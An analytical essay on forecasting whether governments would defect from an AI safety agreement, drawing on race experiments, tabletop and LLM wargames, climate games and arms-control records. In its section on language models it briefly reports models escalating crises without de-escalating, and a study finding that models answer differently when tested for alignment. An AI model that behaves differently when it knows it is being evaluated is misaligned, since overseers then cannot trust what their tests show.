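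Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is barely significant, and the lower risk may not have caused it. The researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

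In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the most detailed regressions is about 0.6, which makes the odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival did.

The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general tendency, gives a weaker result. Its coefficient of 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times higher, just misses statistical significance. This regression may understate the response because it attributes some of the players' influence on each other to the pair's general tendency. Players matched at random have little reason to share a tendency unless they have already influenced each other.

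The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. But this estimate is statistically significant only in the model that also controls for the player's first move, and only barely (p = 0.048). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates have the opposite sign, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

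The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from that of the player's character, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe these results as associations rather than causal effects. An experimenter could test the effect of position directly by giving one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

The best-supported of these findings is that players tend to match their rival's last move. It is also the least new. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that it fits the tit-for-tat strategies common in abstract repeated games. Finding reciprocity under the race framing too makes the pattern more credible, but a forecaster learns little from it beyond what the abstract games had already shown.

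### How the risk changes the game

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and neither player changes course. Two Safe players tie, and each earns 50 for the race and 9 for the rounds, or 59. Two Unsafe players also tie, and each earns 50 + 18 = 68 but keeps it only if no setback occurs. A lone Unsafe player wins and has 100 + 21.6 = 121.6 at stake, while the Safe rival gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

| Average earnings over nine rounds | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
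|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe, each | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe, each | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in a Safe rival at which Safe pays | Never pays | 68% | 3% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if they both choose it than if they both avoid it. Game theorists call this deadlock. The players have no reason to want a safety agreement, so choosing Unsafe doesn't show that they are unable to cooperate. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. It is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the groups faced a risk in that range.

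Players in the real experiment could change course, which alters the incentives again. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, and the other chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. The second player wins by half a step with 110.4 points. Because that player takes a risk in only one of nine rounds, the chance of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%. The strategy therefore earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout.

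Copying can also protect a cautious player. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind. That player loses the race but can't suffer a setback, and earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points. At a maximum risk of 90%, the winner earns less than that, only 11.8 points on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching strategy, for four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. But participants in the 90% group chose Unsafe more than half the time, as often as those in the 60% group.

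A model in which successful strategies spread by imitation fitted the data more closely, once it allowed for a good deal of random behaviour. The closer fit is weak support for the model, because a population with equal numbers of the four strategies would choose Unsafe half the time, whatever the payoffs.

The race also omits harm to others. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with advanced AI could harm the rival and people who had no part in the race. Suppose a setback for either player wiped out both players' earnings. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who both chose Unsafe could then expect only 10.9 each, because neither would keep any earnings unless both escaped a setback. Among players who never change course, Safe would be the better choice for anyone more than 46% sure that the rival would play Safe, down from 68%. The experiment therefore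 makes restraint less attractive than it would be for governments that fear a common disaster. Harm to outsiders would restrain only players who cared about them.

The players could not negotiate, sign an agreement or hide what they had done, so their Unsafe choices resemble open racing without a treaty more than secret cheating. The 56% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often governments would violate an AI agreement.

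### What a tabletop exercise can reveal

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI, includes much that the online race lacks. In the usual version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, each team invents and commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

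*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. It reports that few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and that defections from those agreements were common. The rules help to produce these defections, so their frequency can't be read directly as a rate of treaty violation. After the teams reach an agreement, the facilitator may run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put more effort into verification, but the check prompts players to consider it, and they don't have to persuade a ministry to pay for it.

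The facilitators say that at least one party usually defected, which doesn't mean that most parties did. If each of four parties had a 25% chance of defecting and decided independently, at least one would defect in 68% of games. The games also end within hours, which leaves little time for retaliation.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games had agreements or how many of those agreements failed. Even exact counts would be weak evidence. If four out of five agreements had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 28% to over 99%. That interval would also be valid only if the games were a random sample, and they were not. Groups arranged games because they were interested in AI or its risks, and five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, whose members tend to worry about those risks. The groups included AI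 companies, insurers, think tanks and students, but the researchers list no category for governments.

The evidence about what happened in the games is also limited, because it comes mainly from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that they built some assumptions into the game. For example, they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so their finding that governments usually react too late is partly a product of the rules.

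The facilitators found that players acting as China tended to be at least as careful about AI safety as those acting as the United States. But most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The Chinese government's caution in these games is therefore evidence of how Western participants imagine China.

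To find out whether verification reduces cheating, researchers would have to randomly assign games to rules with and without it. Suppose they ran 20 games of each kind, about as many in total as the facilitators ran in four years. If verification cut the share of broken agreements from 80% to 50%, a standard test would detect this large effect only about half the time.

A few unrandomised games can still reveal possibilities that a simpler experiment excludes. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Players in the online race could not attack, and a forecaster who thinks only about complying or cheating might overlook the possibility. Espionage was also widespread, and teams that had done well sometimes found late in the game that others had stolen their models. A limit on training would not prevent a state from catching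 up by theft.

The facilitators came to believe from the games that an agreement often needs to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states, because a state that fears domination by the winner may fight to prevent it. They also found that a change of party in the White House tended to disrupt earlier agreements. Both ideas are worth checking against history. A single game in which a treaty fails because it lacks a provision is reason enough to ask about that provision, but it doesn't show how often such treaties fail.

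### From expert wargames to language models

Researchers can randomise wargames if they keep them short. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers randomly varied how accurate a new AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and whether China then tried to escalate the crisis or keep the status quo. Only China's posture had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended.

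The other two results are weak evidence that the conditions don't matter, because each comparison had only about 24 teams per side. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in a choice that half of the teams make. Recruiting a few hundred more experts would be slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could play instead.

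Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are all now old models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at frequencies statistically indistinguishable from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from each other. When a model wrote out a discussion among the simulated advisers, the advisers rarely disagreed, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony".

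The models also failed to reproduce the effect of team members' dispositions. Describing every simulated team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. Jost and colleagues linked advisers' dispositions to real American decisions, so a simulation in which dispositions have no effect can't show what happens when a government replaces its defence minister.

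It is still unclear whether newer models can stand in for people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of MBA students in four simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round.

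Even the first-round figures are hard to interpret. Each country or organisation was played by only one group of students, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. A model that matched the students perfectly would also still be reproducing the decisions of students rather than officials.

How cooperative the models appear also depends on the scenario. Solopova and colleagues found that models mostly justified their actions in cooperative terms, with little adversarial reasoning. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes much harsher play in 21 simulated crises, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure. Human leaders sometimes do, as when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962.

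Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. A researcher who had run only one version would have missed that the deadline changed which model was the more effective strategist. Payne himself says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier simulation in which five models played groups of eight nations through a 14-day crisis. All were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. These results could reflect the models' training, the scenario or the available actions, and researchers can't tell which without human players in the same simulation. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026)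 reports that testing can also change the models' answers.

Calibration is possible where people have already played the game. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 121 two-player games, including prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, that visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played.

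| Player | Average cooperation | Pattern across the games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – |
| Llama | 40% | Close to people's |
| Qwen | 57% | Close to equilibrium play |
| Mistral | 72% | More cooperative when mutual cooperation paid at least as much as exploiting a cooperator |

Llama followed the human pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.89, but only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues guided it through the reasoning and used another model to filter out illogical answers. When they simply asked for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. They could see which model and method worked because they had the human results. Someone predicting how governments would treat an AI agreement has no such results to check against, and would have to choose among models whose average cooperation ranges from 40% to 72%.

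Running a model more often doesn't solve this problem. Ten thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of how often that model cooperates when given those instructions, but they would be more like interviewing one unusual person ten thousand times than interviewing ten thousand independent officials. Models are more useful for preparing experiments, for instance by finding ambiguous instructions or suggesting new games to test. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used theirs to suggest new games and registered predictions before people had played them.

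A model's choices are directly relevant to what a state will do if its officials take advice from that model. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis. If a government relied on a model that never recommended backing down, a forecaster would want to know which model it was, what instructions it had, and how often officials followed its advice.

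## Checks against conduct outside the laboratory

People's choices in games need checking against what they do elsewhere, just as language models need checking against people's choices in games. Checking people's choices is fairly easy for individuals, since a researcher can have people play a game and then watch what they do outside it. Nobody can do that with governments, so the evidence on states is less direct. It comes from experiments repeated in several countries, comparisons of climate games with climate policy, and records of how rivals treat each other and whether they keep their treaties.

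### The same people in and out of the laboratory

*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) is the broadest check on individuals. Social preference games, such as the dictator and ultimatum games, measure how much people care about what others earn. The working paper, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), describes the experiment in detail. The 363 participants, mostly current and former London students, came to a laboratory on three days of the same week. They played seven games on the second day. On the third, the researchers paid them in notes and coins, and a research assistant approached them as they left. Depending on the day, the assistant asked for help with two bulky boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

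Of those asked, 88% carried the boxes and 70% lent their phones, but their decisions in the games did not predict who would help. The researchers calculated 48 correlations between game decisions and conduct outside the laboratory, and only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or so expected by chance. They think that one, a correlation of 0.54 between sending money in a trust game and giving to the children's charity, is probably spurious. Game decisions were slightly better at matching what people said they had done in the past, such as giving to strangers, but none of those correlations exceeded 0.2.

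*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) also reviews earlier comparisons of conduct in games with conduct outside them, and reports that 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant and that the average was 0.14. If half of all players cooperate in a game and half of all people are generous outside it, a correlation of 0.14 means that 57% of the cooperators are generous, compared with 43% of the others. Knowing how a person played would therefore only slightly improve a guess about what that person would do outside the game.

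With about 50 people, as in most of the staged situations, a standard test would detect a correlation of 0.14 only about one time in six. Some of the 48 comparisons used more people, however, and by a rough calculation about eight should have been significant if the true correlations had all been that large. The link in this experiment was therefore probably weaker.

Noise is part of the reason. Someone who is late for a train may refuse to carry a box, whatever they are usually like. If reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects a lasting disposition, then

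observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the act).

If a single game decision and a single act outside the laboratory each have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 produces an observed correlation of only 0.15. Averaging ten game decisions and ten acts raises both reliabilities to about 0.81 and the observed correlation to about 0.4. Games do predict better when researchers average this way. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a government will break a particular agreement has to predict one act, so only the game decisions can be averaged, which would raise the correlation to about 0.25.

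### Where play has matched conduct

In some comparisons, laboratory play matches conduct outside the laboratory more closely. Hargreaves-Heap, Verschoor and Zizzo (2012), in *A test of the experimental method in the spirit of Popper*, followed the philosopher Karl Popper's advice to test a hypothesis where it could easily fail. They chose a population known to behave quite differently from how people usually behave in laboratory experiments. These people's play matched their known conduct, whereas they should have played like everyone else if the laboratory setting determined how people play.

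This finding is consistent with the London result, because differences between populations can be large and consistent even if the differences among a few hundred students are mostly noise. But it covers only one population, so it shows that laboratory play can track conduct elsewhere but not how often it does.

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi 2010) describes a case closer to a treaty. In Ethiopia, 49 groups of forest users shared woodland that any member could overuse. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who cooperate in a game if others do, managed their forests more successfully, and conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol. Nobody assigned them to groups at random, so a well-run forest may have made its users more cooperative. Still, the pattern fits the repeated games, where cooperation depended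 on watching others and responding.

The link seems to be weaker for people doing a public job. *Dictator games in the lab and in nature* studied primary school teachers in Uganda, where teacher absence is a serious problem. It compared how much they gave to parents in a dictator game with how much time they spent teaching. The more generous teachers taught only slightly more.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tried to find out what makes a game predict behavior well. Each of 440 people, nearly all students, took part in one of three experiments. Days later, a collector with a charity bucket approached them in a university square. About 100 people played each version of a dictator game, and each version resembled the encounter in the square more closely than the last.

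| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Money from the experimenter, shared with another participant | 0.21 |
| The same, but shared with a charity | 0.18 |
| The player earns the money first | 0.58 |
| The player also hands it to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came when players had to earn the money, while the last step made no significant difference. People who had not played any game gave about as much in the square as players did, so playing does not seem to have affected giving there. The more realistic games were no better at predicting whether people clicked on an email about volunteering, a second measure of generosity.

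The final version was almost the same act as the one it predicted, with a different charity and a different door. The correlation of 0.65 therefore measures how consistently people behave in nearly identical situations more than it measures generosity in general. A laboratory can't reproduce two governments limiting their most valuable technology the way it can reproduce a charity collection. For a forecaster, the closest equivalent to the last row of the table is probably a government's own conduct under an earlier agreement that required similar sacrifices and inspections.

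Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, list the settings where researchers expect these games to predict well. They read 52 articles from leading economics journals, used ChatGPT-4o to extract claims from another 433, and surveyed 89 members of a mailing list for experimental economists. Of 22 kinds of setting, social and household life ranked first overall and charity second. Negotiations ranked eighth, military actions 17th and the design of international agreements 21st.

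When the survey asked respondents to rate each setting, international agreements came about tenth, but hardly anyone mentioned them unprompted. Few of the people who run these games seem to have had treaties in mind, so the low rank does not mean that economists have tested the games in that setting and found that they predict poorly.

### Four experiments in seven democracies

Political scientists run most of their experiments about wars and treaties in the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) found 369 experimental studies in six journals over two decades, nearly 60% of which used American participants. They then reran four well-known American survey experiments at the same time in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 respondents in each country.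 The effects below are on each experiment's own scale.

| What changed in the text | What respondents judged | Original American effect | Average in seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader makes a threat and backs down, instead of staying out | The leader | −1.36 | −0.66 |
| The adversary is a democracy | A military attack | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Torture breaks international law | The use of torture | −0.20 | −0.19 |
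| A foreign country's policy on investment from abroad | Their own country's policy towards its investors | 0.69 | 0.44 |

All 28 estimates, one for each experiment in each country, had the same sign as the original, and 25 were statistically significant. The clearest failure was in India, where it made almost no difference whether the target of an attack was a democracy. Indian respondents supported democratic norms less than any other sample did, and Bassan-Nygate and colleagues speculate that experience with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for much of its history, may also have mattered.

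The effect sizes were much less stable. Two of the average effects were about half the original ones. Respondents everywhere wanted to treat foreign investors as the investors' own government treated foreigners, but the effect ranged from 0.08 in Japan to 0.98 in Nigeria. A forecaster who applied the American figure for this kind of reciprocity to Japan would have predicted the right direction but missed the size by a factor of five.

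None of the 28 comparisons showed a reversal, which is the best evidence so far that the direction of an effect carries over between countries. But the evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the comparisons came from only four experiments. The researchers chose these partly for their simple designs and robust American effects. Finding no reversals in four experiments is compatible with a true reversal rate of about 50%, whereas finding none in 28 independent comparisons would be unlikely if the rate were above about 10%.

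In a fifth test, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues measured how people judge a leader for getting involved in a confrontation at all. Respondents rewarded this in three countries, punished it in two and were indifferent in two. Hawkish respondents liked it and dovish ones did not, so the average depended on a country's mix of the two and could reverse from one country to another. An official who announces a hard line against a rival's AI programme could therefore gain support in one democracy and lose it in another.

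The respondents were members of the public in democracies, and their answers had no consequences for them. The study supports assuming that a result about American voters also applies to Japanese or German voters, but it doesn't show that the result applies to officials or to anyone in China.

### Climate games

The collective-risk game is the closest that experimenters have come to modelling a particular negotiation between states. In this game, a group that misses a target loses its money with some probability. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six students started with €40 each and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. If they succeeded, they kept whatever they had not paid in, but if they failed, a random draw decided whether they lost that money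 too.

| Chance of losing everything after a failure | Kept if all pay a fair share | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups responded to the danger in the direction that self-interest suggests, but half of them failed even at a 90% risk, when success was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

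Those players knew exactly how much they had to raise, whereas nobody knows exactly how much warming would set off a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separately varied what players knew about the threshold and about the damage. Uncertainty about the damage made little difference, and groups usually avoided disaster. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and disaster became almost inevitable.

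Suppose each country would lose X in a disaster and gives up c for each unit of restraint it provides. The total restraint needed to prevent the disaster is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of W units. Once total restraint is inside that range, one more unit lowers the probability of disaster by 1/W, which is worth X/W to the country that provides it. Providing that unit is in the country's own interest only if W is below X/c. The same unit is worth nX/W to all n countries together, so it is worth providing collectively whenever W is below nX/c. When W is between X/c and nX/c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

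With a loss of 15, a cost of 1 and ten countries, the dilemma arises for every range between 15 and 150 units. The game becomes a stag hunt if the threshold is known, because once the others are one unit short of it, a country can spend 1 to avoid a loss of 15. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range step by step and found such a dividing line, with players mostly failing when the range was wider and often succeeding when it was narrower.

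This complicates the earlier example, in which the fear of losing control of AI turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In that example, racing by either side brought the whole expected loss. If the danger instead begins at some unknown level of capability, each additional bit of restraint lowers the risk only slightly, and the dilemma can return even though both governments are afraid. The problem is smaller when few governments matter. With two countries instead of ten, and the same losses and costs, the dilemma arises only for ranges between 15 and 30 units. Above 30 units, restraint isn't worth its cost even to the two countries combined.

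### What governments did after Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and takes part in a collective review every five years. Governments face no penalty under the agreement for missing their targets. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar arrangement in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players who knew the others would review their conduct announced higher targets and made larger pledges, but contributed little more, if anything.

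The record since then looks much the same. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, yet global emissions were still rising in 2024. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies and 2.3–2.5°C if governments fully carried out their pledges. The agreement aims for well below 2°C, so governments are doing less than they promised, and even their promises fall short of the shared goal. But projections were 3–3.5°C at the time of the agreement, so policy or technology has improved the outlook more than a reader of the experiment might have expected.

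However, a match between a game and history does not show that the same cause produced both. Players in the review experiment fell short because contributing cost them money and others shared the benefit. Governments may have fallen short for that reason, or because fuel taxes lose elections, coal regions have influence in legislatures, or leaders discount damage that will arrive after they retire. The projections may also have improved for another reason, since solar panels became far cheaper over the same decade.

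Weak delivery was also easy to predict. Governments had already struggled to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, the previous climate treaty, and the experimenters knew that when they designed their games. If the probability of weak delivery were, say, 90% with the game's mechanism right and 80% with it wrong, weak delivery would be only about 1.1 times as likely with the mechanism right, so observing it would be little evidence for the game. A correct prediction of something surprising would be much stronger evidence.

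The agreement to protect the ozone layer is compatible with the threshold experiments, even though no one knew of a precise level at which ozone loss would turn catastrophic. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all of the chemicals responsible. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. Both lower c in the formula above, and restraint can then be in a government's interest even when W is large. The case also fits the simpler view that governments keep agreements that cost them little, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

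The game also leaves out withdrawals and changes of government, which shaped the actual history. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time after a change of president. Players in the laboratory could not leave the group or be replaced by someone with opposite views.

### Rivals that answer in kind

Reciprocity is easier to look for in the records of states, because it predicts a pattern over time. Researchers code news reports of what one government does to another on a scale from hostile to friendly, add up the scores by week or month, and estimate an equation such as

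A's conduct now = constant + β × (B's conduct last month) + γ × (A's own conduct last month).

A positive β means that A becomes friendlier after B does, and γ measures habit. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) applied similar methods to the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found that the great powers tended to reciprocate and also showed considerable inertia. The reciprocity agrees in direction with results from the repeated games and from the online race in which players tended to match a rival's last move.

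β is not a treatment effect, however. A crisis in a third country can make both governments more hostile, one a few weeks after the other, without either reacting to its rival. Governments also act on what they expect. If A learns in private that B is about to make a concession and responds first, the data will show B following A.

A larger gap for AI diplomacy is that event data include only what journalists could see, so they cover threats, visits and sanctions but not hidden training runs. They support a forecast that a government will answer an open breach with one of its own, but not an estimate of how often rivals cheat in secret.

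### States that sign what they mean to keep

Records of treaty compliance are the closest evidence to what a forecaster wants to predict, and most of them look encouraging, but governments choose which treaties to sign. Suppose that, of 100 states, 60 would avoid some weapon with or without a treaty and 40 would build it regardless. If 55 of the first group and five of the second sign, 92% of the signatories comply and only 12.5% of the other states avoid the weapon, even though the treaty has changed no state's behavior.

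The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so its compliance shows little about what the treaty achieved. The Soviet Union also signed, then used the treaty as cover for a vast secret programme.

Governments also choose what a treaty requires. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that compliance is often high because agreements require little more than states would do anyway. Deeper agreements, which require more change, make cheating more tempting and need stronger enforcement. On this view, a record of 95% compliance with shallow treaties is no basis for expecting 95% compliance with a limit on the most advanced AI.

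Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by comparing signatories with similar states that did not sign. The best-known dispute concerns a commitment by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the commitment complied more. Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that much of this difference reflected which governments chose to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied with matched comparisons and found that the commitment still made a difference. In a case closer to AI, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lowered the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons, even after they adjusted for the kinds of states that join. Statistical adjustment cannot capture everything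 a government knows about its own plans, but this result makes it hard to argue that selection explains all compliance.

Inspection seems to matter as well. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each side's inspectors watched. Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The Biological Weapons Convention never had inspections, and the largest known breach of it began almost at once. Repeated games with slow detection would predict this order of events. But missiles are much easier to count than vials, and negotiators tend to agree on inspections where cheating was already hard to hide, so the contrast probably overstates what inspections alone achieved.

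## Which evidence should change a prediction of defection, and by how much

No limit on advanced AI exists yet for governments to keep or break, so there are no breaches to count. People who predict defection therefore have to argue from incentives.

### Why people expect governments to defect

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him at length to answer him. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Breaking out of a treaty would be easy, and each government would be tempted to do it and afraid that the other would do it first.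 He adds that climate treaties, which he considers a far easier case, have not gone well. But climate is harder in one respect, because many more governments have to act.

In a 2026 post on X quoted in the same essay, Hunter Ash focuses on retaliation. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and fire back if attacked. But if building a superintelligence amounts to using it, a government that holds back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

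Others expect states to refuse a deal rather than cheat on one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to use a threat to encourage a mutual one. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In the same article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed AI's value for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

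Some people building AI fear falling behind but don't want to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but says that not building the technology could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. An OpenAI scientist quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Someone who would slow down if the rival did too is playing a stag hunt, not the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

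### The reply that the race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a model. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to a rival's controlled AI costs the same amount. If either side builds, there is a probability p that the winner loses control, which costs both sides D. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. A government that builds while its rival holds back can therefore expect

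(1 − p)W − pD.

Holding back together is better than defecting alone if p, the probability that defecting causes a catastrophe, is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad a catastrophe is. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Ash's figure of more than 50% would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

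The essay is right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, which answers Ash's claim about what kind of game this is. But the harm from losing does affect how much a government has to trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. The table shows the trust required, calculated from the same model with D at nine times W and an equal chance of winning if both race.

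| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holding back never pays | Holding back never pays |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% |

So Aschenbrenner can be wrong about which game states are playing and still be right that a treaty would be unstable. A government that sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, and thinks defeat would be five times as bad as victory would be good, would prefer that both sides stop. But it will race anyway unless it is at least 71% sure that its rival will stop too. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

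The model also depends on what leaders believe about p. As evidence that decision-makers take the danger seriously, the essay cites company heads, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10% or more. But company heads don't sign treaties, and with D at nine times W, 10% is exactly the threshold between the two games. The essay also mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of losing control of AI, though it says it is hard to know what to make of this. One reader replied that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, which would raise the threshold back to 50%.

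A government that expects to win may not want an agreement. The essay allows for this in a footnote. In its model, a government with an 80% chance of winning that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% does slightly better if both sides race than if both stop. Its rival, with a 20% chance, would much prefer that both stop. Evidence about trust would not make the leading government more willing to negotiate.

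### Where the talks stand in late 2026

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI, but their announcements so far concern warnings and human control. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the exchange that month as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held within their trade consultations.

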